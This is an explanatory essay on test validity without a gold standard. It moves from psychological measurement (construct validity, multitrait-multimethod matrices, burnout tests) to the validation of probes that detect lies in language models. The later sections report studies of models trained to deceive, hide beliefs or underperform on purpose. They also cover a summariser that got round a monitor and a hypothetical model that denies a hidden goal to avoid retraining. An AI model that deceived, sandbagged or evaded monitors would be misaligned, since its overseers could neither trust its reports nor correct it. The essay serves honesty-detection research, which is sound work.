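In the 1950s, psychologists usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's rating. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, objected that the criterion is sometimes no better than the test. They imagined a test that treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter isn't obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots.

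Cronbach and Meehl's alternative starts from a theory of the construct, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. They called these laws a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. A network for depression might include laws that depressed people sleep badly, that bereavement makes depression more likely, and that treatment relieves it. If a questionnaire measures depression, its scores should follow the same laws, and researchers can check whether they do.

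Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing too. More evidence helps to separate the two explanations:

- The scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers consider them, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale.
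- They correlate 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts the students' thinking.
- Patients with anxiety have the highest average score, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis, and people with psychopathic personalities.
- The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career goals, as they probably would if the test measured ambition.

None of these comparisons is a reference standard, and a perfect match with one of them could be evidence against the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church. Churchgoers should score higher on average than other people, but some attend without enthusiasm, so a questionnaire that separated the two groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance instead of attitude.

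With this approach, we can also come to trust a test more than the criterion that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer gained credibility because it roughly agreed with their judgments. Different observers also agreed closely on thermometer readings, the measured melting point of a material hardly varied, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. Now, when the thermometer and someone's hand disagree, we trust the thermometer. A two-by-two table with touch as the reference standard would count every such disagreement as the thermometer's error.

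### What a failed prediction can mean

Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. For example, if scores on a depression questionnaire don't fall after a treatment, the questionnaire might be measuring a lasting gloomy temperament, the treatment might not work, or the researchers might have waited only a week before retesting.

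The choice depends on which part of the network already has the most support. If dozens of trials using other measures have shown that the treatment works, the questionnaire is more likely to be at fault. Researchers may revise the theory instead, for example by distinguishing two types of depression, but they then need new data to test the revision, because otherwise they could explain away any result. Cronbach and Meehl set a stricter rule for people who want to use a test in practice, who should treat a well-founded negative result as a reason to stop.

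The method rarely yields a single number comparable to a sensitivity, but it can sometimes give upper and lower limits. Suppose that researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, about 36% of the variation may reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative, because the test and the puzzle may also share something unrelated to creativity.

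Psychologists use the term "construct validity" more often than they do the work it requires. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify validity by testing a network of this kind, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Two traits and two methods

A network of correlations can mislead if several tests use the same method. Suppose a theory predicts that depression goes with anxiety but not with clumsiness. A researcher measures depression and anxiety with questionnaires, and clumsiness by watching people carry trays. The results may fit the theory only because some people tick "strongly agree" on every questionnaire.

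*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the correlations, as in this invented example for depression and anxiety. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

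| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, interview | Anxiety, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Depression, interview | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Anxiety, interview | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The two measures of depression correlate at 0.55, which would look respectable on its own and is higher than the 0.30 correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. But the depression questionnaire correlates more strongly with the anxiety questionnaire, at 0.60. Compared with the 0.30, sharing a trait adds 0.25 to the correlation and sharing a method adds 0.30, so in this sense the method explains more than the trait does. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits are related in the same pattern whichever method is used, but this requires at least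 three traits.

How much of each score reflects the trait depends on what produces the 0.30 correlation. The percentages below assume that a score is the sum of separate contributions from the trait, the method and chance. If depressed people tend to be anxious, and questionnaires and interviews share no biases, the trait accounts for 55% of the variation in each score and the method for 30%. If depression and anxiety are unrelated, and the 0.30 arises because some people are more willing to admit to problems in any setting, the trait accounts for only 25% and the method for 60%. Both explanations produce the same matrix, so to tell them apart researchers would need a method that doesn't rely on what people admit, or a trait that they have good reason to think is unrelated to depression.

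Campbell and Fiske's published examples mostly looked worse than this one. In a study of schoolchildren, ratings by classmates of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another. Each rating's correlation with a word-association test of the same trait was only 0.10 to 0.16. A study of 166 people compared ratings by peers with objective measures:

| | Intelligence, rated by peers | Effort, rated by peers |
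|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, objective measure | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Effort, objective measure | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The peers' ratings of intelligence correlated as strongly with measured effort as with measured intelligence. Their ratings of intelligence and effort also correlated 0.66 with each other, although the objective measures of these traits correlated only 0.10. The peers apparently gave people who seemed good in one respect credit for the other, which psychologists call a halo effect.

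The best ratings in the paper came from a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of their assertiveness, but 0.48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were.

Variation due to the method is one source of conditional dependence, since two depression questionnaires will share errors if some people exaggerate on both. Even when errors are independent, all the tests may agree because they measure the same wrong thing. Researchers check discriminant validity to address this problem. Adding more depression tests wouldn't reveal it, but adding anxiety tests might. However, the check covers only the traits researchers include, and Campbell and Fiske point out that nobody can show that a trait differs from every other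 trait.

Sometimes two methods barely agree. *A comparison of self report and clinical diagnostic interviews* describes 349 people in Baltimore who had a structured interview about their symptoms and then an examination by psychiatrists who didn't know the interview results. The two methods agreed poorly on major depression (kappa = 0.20), and the structured interview found only 29% of the cases the psychiatrists diagnosed. A major reason was that some people didn't report symptoms they attributed to a life crisis.

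Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations for such a result: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait isn't a single thing. The 29% is a sensitivity only if the psychiatrists were right. They may well have been, since they could ask follow-up questions. But better interviewing can't fully settle whether sleeplessness during a divorce counts as a symptom of depression, because that depends partly on what depression is.

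### Two tests for burnout

Burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment caused by work, has no agreed definition or gold standard. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* (Shoman, Hartnack and colleagues, 2025) used a latent class model to evaluate two tests for it. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI) is a 16-item questionnaire that patients fill in. The Early Detection Tool of Burnout (EDTB) is a form on which a doctor records the patient's complaints and working conditions and concludes whether burnout is present.

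When earlier studies treated the questionnaire as a gold standard, the doctors' form had a specificity of 60% in Belgium and only 29% in Switzerland. Shoman and colleagues combined data from 100 Belgian and 42 Swiss patients and applied Hui and Walter's method for two tests in two populations.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, doctors' form | 91% | 77–100% |
| Specificity, doctors' form | 82% | 59–100% |
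| Sensitivity, questionnaire | 73% | 59–89% |
| Specificity, questionnaire | 73% | 54–94% |
| Prevalence, Belgian patients | 52% | 29–71% |
| Prevalence, Swiss patients | 82% | 58–100% |

The doctors' form looks much better here because the model counts many of the disagreements as errors in the questionnaire. If the estimates are right, about 62% of the Swiss patients who tested negative on the questionnaire did have burnout, so most of the form's apparent false positives in Switzerland were correct.

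The wide intervals reflect the small sample, but not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Shoman and colleagues also fitted models with shared errors, but chose the model with independent errors because the intervals for the covariances included zero. That is weak evidence for independence, because estimating the six unknowns already uses all six free frequencies. The method also requires each test to be equally accurate in both countries. Belgian doctors completed the form during the consultation or right after it, while Swiss doctors completed it later from their clinical reports, so its accuracy could easily have differed between the countries.

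Even if these assumptions hold, the hidden class might not be burnout. Depressed people are often exhausted and lose interest in their work, so both tests may respond to depression. Shoman and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result may mean different things on the two tests, and that researchers still disagree about whether burnout is a yes-or-no condition or a matter of degree. They left a thorough assessment of the tests' validity to other work.

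A multitrait-multimethod matrix would be a good next step. The doctors' form already has a space for a diagnosis of depression, so researchers could add a depression questionnaire and compare the correlations. If the burnout questionnaire agreed as closely with the doctors' verdicts on depression as with those on burnout, the 91% might still be the form's sensitivity to some kind of distress, but there would be little reason to call that distress burnout.

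### The dispute over what validity is

Psychologists disagree about what this evidence is meant to show. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury rise. The paper concludes that researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

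One argument for this view is that a measure can have the right correlations for the wrong reason. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes up with vocabulary, years of schooling and the difficulty of the books they read, much as reading test scores do. But learning to read doesn't make children's feet grow, so shoe size isn't a measure of reading. A researcher who compared children of the same age would notice the problem, but only after thinking of age as an explanation. A researcher using the causal definition would ask from the start whether reading ability affects shoe size.

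The network may also be too vague to give a construct a clear meaning. Borsboom's thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that psychologists usually have only "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl admitted much of this. They described a personality scale developed on patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Professional actors also scored high on it, as did hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and Cronbach and Meehl argued that clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results. That is some evidence for the scale, but a theory loose enough to cover both groups could probably have fit many other results too.

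Samuel Messick and Michael Kane hold the other main view, that validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of scores and not to the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". US professional standards for testing now define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this definition because it treats interpretation and use as one idea.

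Burnout illustrates the case for including a test's use in judgments of its validity. Shoman and colleagues report that 14 of 34 European and neighbouring countries recognise burnout as an occupational disease and compensate workers for it. A questionnaire that works well in an anonymous staff survey may work badly when the answers determine who gets paid. Calling it "valid" without stating the purpose could mislead a compensation office.

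Cizek replies in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether to use it are separate questions that require different methods. A test can measure burnout accurately and still be a poor basis for compensation, for example because it is too expensive. But faking is harder to separate from meaning, because if claimants exaggerate, the prospect of money causes some of the differences in their scores, along with burnout. The causal definition can account for this only if we consider who is taking the test and why, which is a large part of what Messick and Kane wanted.

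*Truth and evidence* is where the two sides are furthest apart.

*Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) criticises Kane's view that validity depends on how well the evidence supports a claim. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and they had ways of measuring it. If the evidence available at the time supported their interpretation of the measurements, Kane's view seems to imply that the interpretation was valid, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

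A defender of Kane could accept this and say that "valid" works like "justified". The chemists were justified in their belief, and later chemists were justified in abandoning it. People can compare a test with the truth only through evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers can adopt a construct but never show it to be correct. The causal definition explains what would make a depression questionnaire valid, but researchers who accept it still have to find out whether depression exists as a single attribute and causes the scores. Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, counts this burden of proof against the definition.

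Newton also objects that a test can be valid under the causal definition but useless for measuring. Suppose a test is positive for 51% of people with depression and 49% of everyone else, and depression causes the difference. The test meets both conditions, but its result barely changes the probability that someone has depression. According to Newton, Borsboom and his colleagues accept this conclusion. It makes more sense if validity concerns only what a test measures, and sensitivity and specificity describe how well the test measures it.

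The causal view suits sensitivity and specificity better, because it requires that something exists for the test to be right or wrong about. Evidence that a questionnaire is useful doesn't show that such a thing exists. Researchers can also define a condition by agreement, as the DSM does with its list of symptoms, and measure how often a test matches a careful application of the definition. This gives a real measure of accuracy, but only of accuracy at applying the definition, and it changes if the definition does.

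Clinicians can make some decisions without knowing whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Assessing case definitions in the absence of a diagnostic gold standard* suggests treating a diagnosis as a useful way of classifying people to prevent or manage illness, not necessarily as the name of a disease process. In the example of 1,000 people, a clinic could offer appointments to the 160 who tested positive and check whether the appointments helped, without deciding whether the questionnaire's sensitivity was 90% or 75%.

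## Why is it hard to get verified labels for AI truth detectors, and what do the detectors measure?

An AI developer could use a truth detector the way the clinic uses its questionnaire, by investigating whatever it flags and seeing whether that uncovers real problems. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors. A detector could be useful in this way even if it responded to misbehaviour in general instead of to lies. The strong hope is that a detector would support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developers' control. To make such claims, developers need to know what the detector measures and how often it is right, and they need correct labels to learn either.

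### What a detector might be tracking

A detector's score could depend on whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model intends to deceive, whether someone has told the model to play a part, or simply what the model is about to say. In ordinary use these constructs mostly go together. An assistant that answers a question correctly usually says something true that it believes, with no intention to deceive and no part to play. They come apart in cases like these invented ones:

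| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model intend to deceive? | Is it playing a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a wrong date that it learned in training | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model told to play a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| A model with a hidden goal denies having one, to avoid retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
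| A sales bot praises a car's excellent engine to distract from its bad brakes | No | No | Yes | No |

A probe may be able to predict the answer a model is about to give, such as "yes" or "no", from the activations shortly before the model outputs it, without detecting anything about truth or belief.

### Three ways to mislabel a lie

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three kinds of cases where it is unclear whether a label is right.

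Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any plan to fool a predator, whereas a poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to believe it. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either, and its owner might find out by acting sceptical and watching whether the dog changes its approach. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to get round the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way.

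A model that seems to lie may be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. Under MASK's rules this reply is a lie, although it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

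The prompt may also have changed what the model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in a neutral conversation and assume that it still holds under a different prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of claiming to be Qwen. Telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity in the MASK scenarios, and it also worked when the instructions said "pretend you are Qwen". This contrast suggests that Gemini was doing more than obeying instructions when it was told that it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues think that a plausible prompt may change the model's belief, in which case Gemini's claim was false but not a lie.

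Researchers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and all it can do in a conversation is make more statements. When two of its statements contradict each other, it isn't obvious which one expresses the belief.

Labels can also be wrong when the answer key is wrong. One dataset treats a model's wrong answer to a question about hazardous science as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in a harmless context. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, and it disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

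### Possible ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are useful but none is enough.

Researchers could look for any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions, which is how Cooney and colleagues define a lie. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.

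Researchers could instead take their labels from the chain of thought, where a model sometimes writes that it intends to deceive. That would settle those cases, but it would also label a response honest whenever the model deceived without writing about it, so a detector that recognised only written plans would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues add that future models may need less written reasoning to deceive, or may learn to disguise it.

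A third approach is to train a known belief into a model, for example with documents from a fictional world where some false claim is true. This doesn't always work, so researchers still have to check whether the model believes the claim. Checking is harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Deception may be easier to interpret in realistic tasks, because a model's actions can contradict what it says. But the model's behaviour in these tasks also has more possible explanations, and it may be mostly reflex.

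Finally, detectors developed on simple lies may work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody could show that they do without strategic lies to test them on.

They also suggest testing detectors with games, which avoids the need to label individual statements. Two equally good players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is useful. But it may have learned only clues specific to that game, such as which role the liars usually have.

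### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues combined model organisms with labels from written reasoning. They first reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Many earlier organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without special training. It falsely reported having hidden behaviours on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

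The researchers then made 13 model organisms of seven types from those two Qwen models. Both models write out their reasoning. One type fabricates academic citations about AI safety, another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and a third believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. For each type, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, and had another model edit them for consistency. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited responses.

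To check the beliefs, the researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave the gender and maths models new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believes the user is female should write "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of such tasks for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. An earlier model organism that was supposed to believe the user was male did so in 49%. Even a model that held the belief firmly wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

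For comparison, the researchers had each of 31 open-weight models give about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. On this test, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71).

The table gives two measures of performance. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a detector that guesses, or that flags everything, scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and random guessing again scores 0.5.

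| Detector (medians) | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answer probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language-model judge that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

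Part of the probes' decline comes from their thresholds. The probe that averages its scores over the reply still ranks lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is barely above chance. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold worked poorly on the trained models. A developer would need labelled lies of the right kind to choose a better one.

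Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning caused the decline by giving the instructions for the gender secret to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The probe that averages over the reply and the classifier on answer probabilities scored about 0.5 on these prompted lies too, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not fine-tuning produced it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

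### Why checking beliefs is circular

To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already detect, and the lies this leaves out may be the most important ones.

In this study, the researchers verified the model's beliefs by looking for them in its reasoning, which the judge also reads. As an invented example, suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals its true belief in 60 of them. If a judge catches 90% of those 60 but only 10% of the other 40, its sensitivity is 58%. If the researchers keep only the 60 verified lies, its sensitivity appears to be 90%. This is similar to including a new test in the reference standard used to evaluate it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's 0.82 is partly due to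 how they selected the lies.

The judge depends heavily on the models' reasoning. In their prompted test, it scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning, and 0.74 to 0.99 on the others.

The check may also overestimate how well the probes detect well-hidden lies. A belief that a model writes down may be easier to read from its activations than one it never expresses, so even scores of 0.50 to 0.65 could be too high.

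Other ways of verifying a model's beliefs also have weaknesses. Researchers can look for the belief in other conversations, but the model may not hold it in the conversation where the model seems to lie. They can look for it in the model's activations, but that method is very similar to the probe they want to test. They can also infer the belief from how they trained the model, but the training may not have instilled it.

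### Role-play and instructions

Even with correct labels, a detector can score well by tracking something else that coincides with lying in the test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. Three language models answered each question once as a normal assistant and once as the persona, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers count the persona's false answers as lies because they contradict what the assistant says by default. They chose this definition for safety, because a user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a part. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs would fail by this definition, though it might measure those beliefs well.

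Most of the eight published probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But the persona prompt always came with a false answer, and a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers after the persona prompt. In a separate test, following instructions conflicted with telling the truth. A model might have to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe would compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows the AUROC for five of the published probes and the researchers' own, using Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate the false answer as more honest.

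| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
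| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five published probes in the table did worse than chance on the instruction test, including the two that had scored well on the personas. They seem to respond to disobedience at least as much as to falsehood. Disobedience and falsehood usually occur together because developers train models to be honest, so a false answer normally breaks a rule. Only one of the eight published probes scored above 0.5 on the instruction test, and it ranked every pair in the wrong order on another test, in which a character privately held a false belief.

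The researchers trained their own probe on true and false statements, plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. As they note, its perfect score on the instruction test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence that breaking the link between truth and obedience in the training data makes a probe more accurate.

### The true answer and the prescribed answer

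Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this confusion can arise even when every label is correct. In a simple game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Suppose that researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true answer and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same there, so the training labels can't determine which of them the probe learns. With rivals the two answers are always opposite, and therefore:

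AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for the lie the game prescribed. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Because the model always gave rivals the prescribed answer, we can't tell from these conversations whether the first probe had followed what the game prescribed or what the model was about to say.

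Testing a probe on more honest conversations would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both groups found nothing in the early layers but reached 1.000 in later ones. This is evidence against simple copying. The remedy still has a serious limitation, because training on rivals requires labelled lies, which a developer who suspects a model of lying may not have.

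### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

Von Klinski and colleagues defined the assistant's default belief as the one that counts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether role-playing can change what a model treats as true. For 15 historical personas, including Darwin, they compared false claims the person would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with false claims the person would have rejected.

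The researchers measured belief in two ways. A truth probe scored each claim on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. In separate behavioural tests, they presented the claim as the model's own statement, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
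|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training teaches the model a persona's values and has it describe itself in character. In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow bad behaviour, here harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. The model trained this way has no historical persona, so the last row uses other false claims. The +0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, while the percentages cover 13 kinds of claim.

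A model trained on in-character answers plays Darwin convincingly but usually backs down when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompting alone also changed what the model said much more than it changed its probe scores. In such cases it seems reasonable to say that the model doesn't believe what it says in character. That would be much more doubtful after character training or emergent misalignment, so a researcher who labelled every false statement by a persona as a lie would be mixing the two kinds of case.

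However, the study relies on a truth probe. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a similar probe, trained on plain statements without a chat format, separated true from false persona answers poorly (0.63). Sturgeon and colleagues put their claims in the user's message rather than the model's reply, and confirmed that their probe still worked on simple facts in a chat format. The behavioural tests also support the probe to some extent. For models trained on answers in character, a claim's probe score correlated with whether the model defended the claim (0.21 on average). The models defended high-scoring claims about 27% of the time and low-scoring ones 7% of the time.

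### Validity criteria for probes

A correlation of 0.21 between two methods is weak evidence of convergent validity. To build a multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers might measure belief and obedience, each with a probe and a behavioural test, and check whether the two measures of belief agree more closely than the two probes do. The instruction test covers part of this comparison by checking whether a truth probe mainly measures obedience.

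*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), proposes five validity criteria for probes. Four of them are:

- Correlation: the probe works on new statements about the topic it was trained on, such as the locations of other cities.
- Generalisation: it also works on other topics, such as what medicines treat.
- Manipulation: pushing the model's activations in the direction that the probe has found changes the model's output.
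- Locality: the push affects the correct word more than a random one.

Testing whether a probe generalises across topics resembles testing convergent validity, but it is a weaker test because the topic changes while the method stays the same. A probe that tracked obedience instead of truth could pass if the true statements about both cities and medicines were also the obedient ones.

The study's data include a useful check of truth against a rival construct, a comparison that none of these four criteria makes directly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether these are true, yet probes trained to separate true from false often confidently classified them as true or false. The same problem may affect statements about real places. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false,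 but a model that never learned about Bissau has no belief for the probe to detect, so the label reflects only what people know.

Manipulation tests whether what the probe reads affects the model's output. The causal definition of validity sounds similar but concerns a different link, because it requires the attribute to cause the test's scores. A probe can pass one kind of test and fail another. For example, one probe in the study affected the output nearly as strongly as the best one (0.41 against 0.44 on a standardised scale) but generalised poorly. In Jayabahu's game, the probe with an AUROC of 1.000 had little influence, and pushing the activations in its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

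How researchers build a probe can also affect its performance more than they expect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a prompt had asked the model to be honest or deceptive. The same statement followed either prompt, so the label recorded which instruction the model received, not whether the statement was true. The wording of the two prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, and the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. On one set of MASK scenarios, the AUROC was 0.374 with the standard wording and 0.697 with prompts about dishonesty under pressure. This is a large method effect, but it concerns the performance of whole probes, whereas a multitrait-multimethod matrix concerns individual scores.

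Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a probe for the kind of deception they are worried about. The best single probe raised the average AUROC across ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows the type of deception in advance could get much of the gain.

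Tests of whether a probe tracks something other than truth cover only the alternatives that researchers think of. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests of this kind. But when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, so it was probably tracking something else that nobody had tested for.

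## Which assumptions could hold for AI truth detectors?

A developer who has several lie detectors but no reliable labels is in much the same position as a doctor who has several imperfect tests and no gold standard. The developer could run every detector on the same replies and fit a latent class model to the verdicts. For the estimates to be right, the detectors would have to err independently, respond to only two classes of reply, and do better than chance, and each detector would have to be equally accurate in all the populations the developer compares. The language model would also have to behave the same whether or not anyone tests it, which developers can't take for granted the way doctors usually can with patients' blood.

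### Shared errors among language models

Judges are language models, so it matters whether different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, and agreement was highest when both models in a pair were accurate.

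A question itself can lead models to the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and one contained a misprint.

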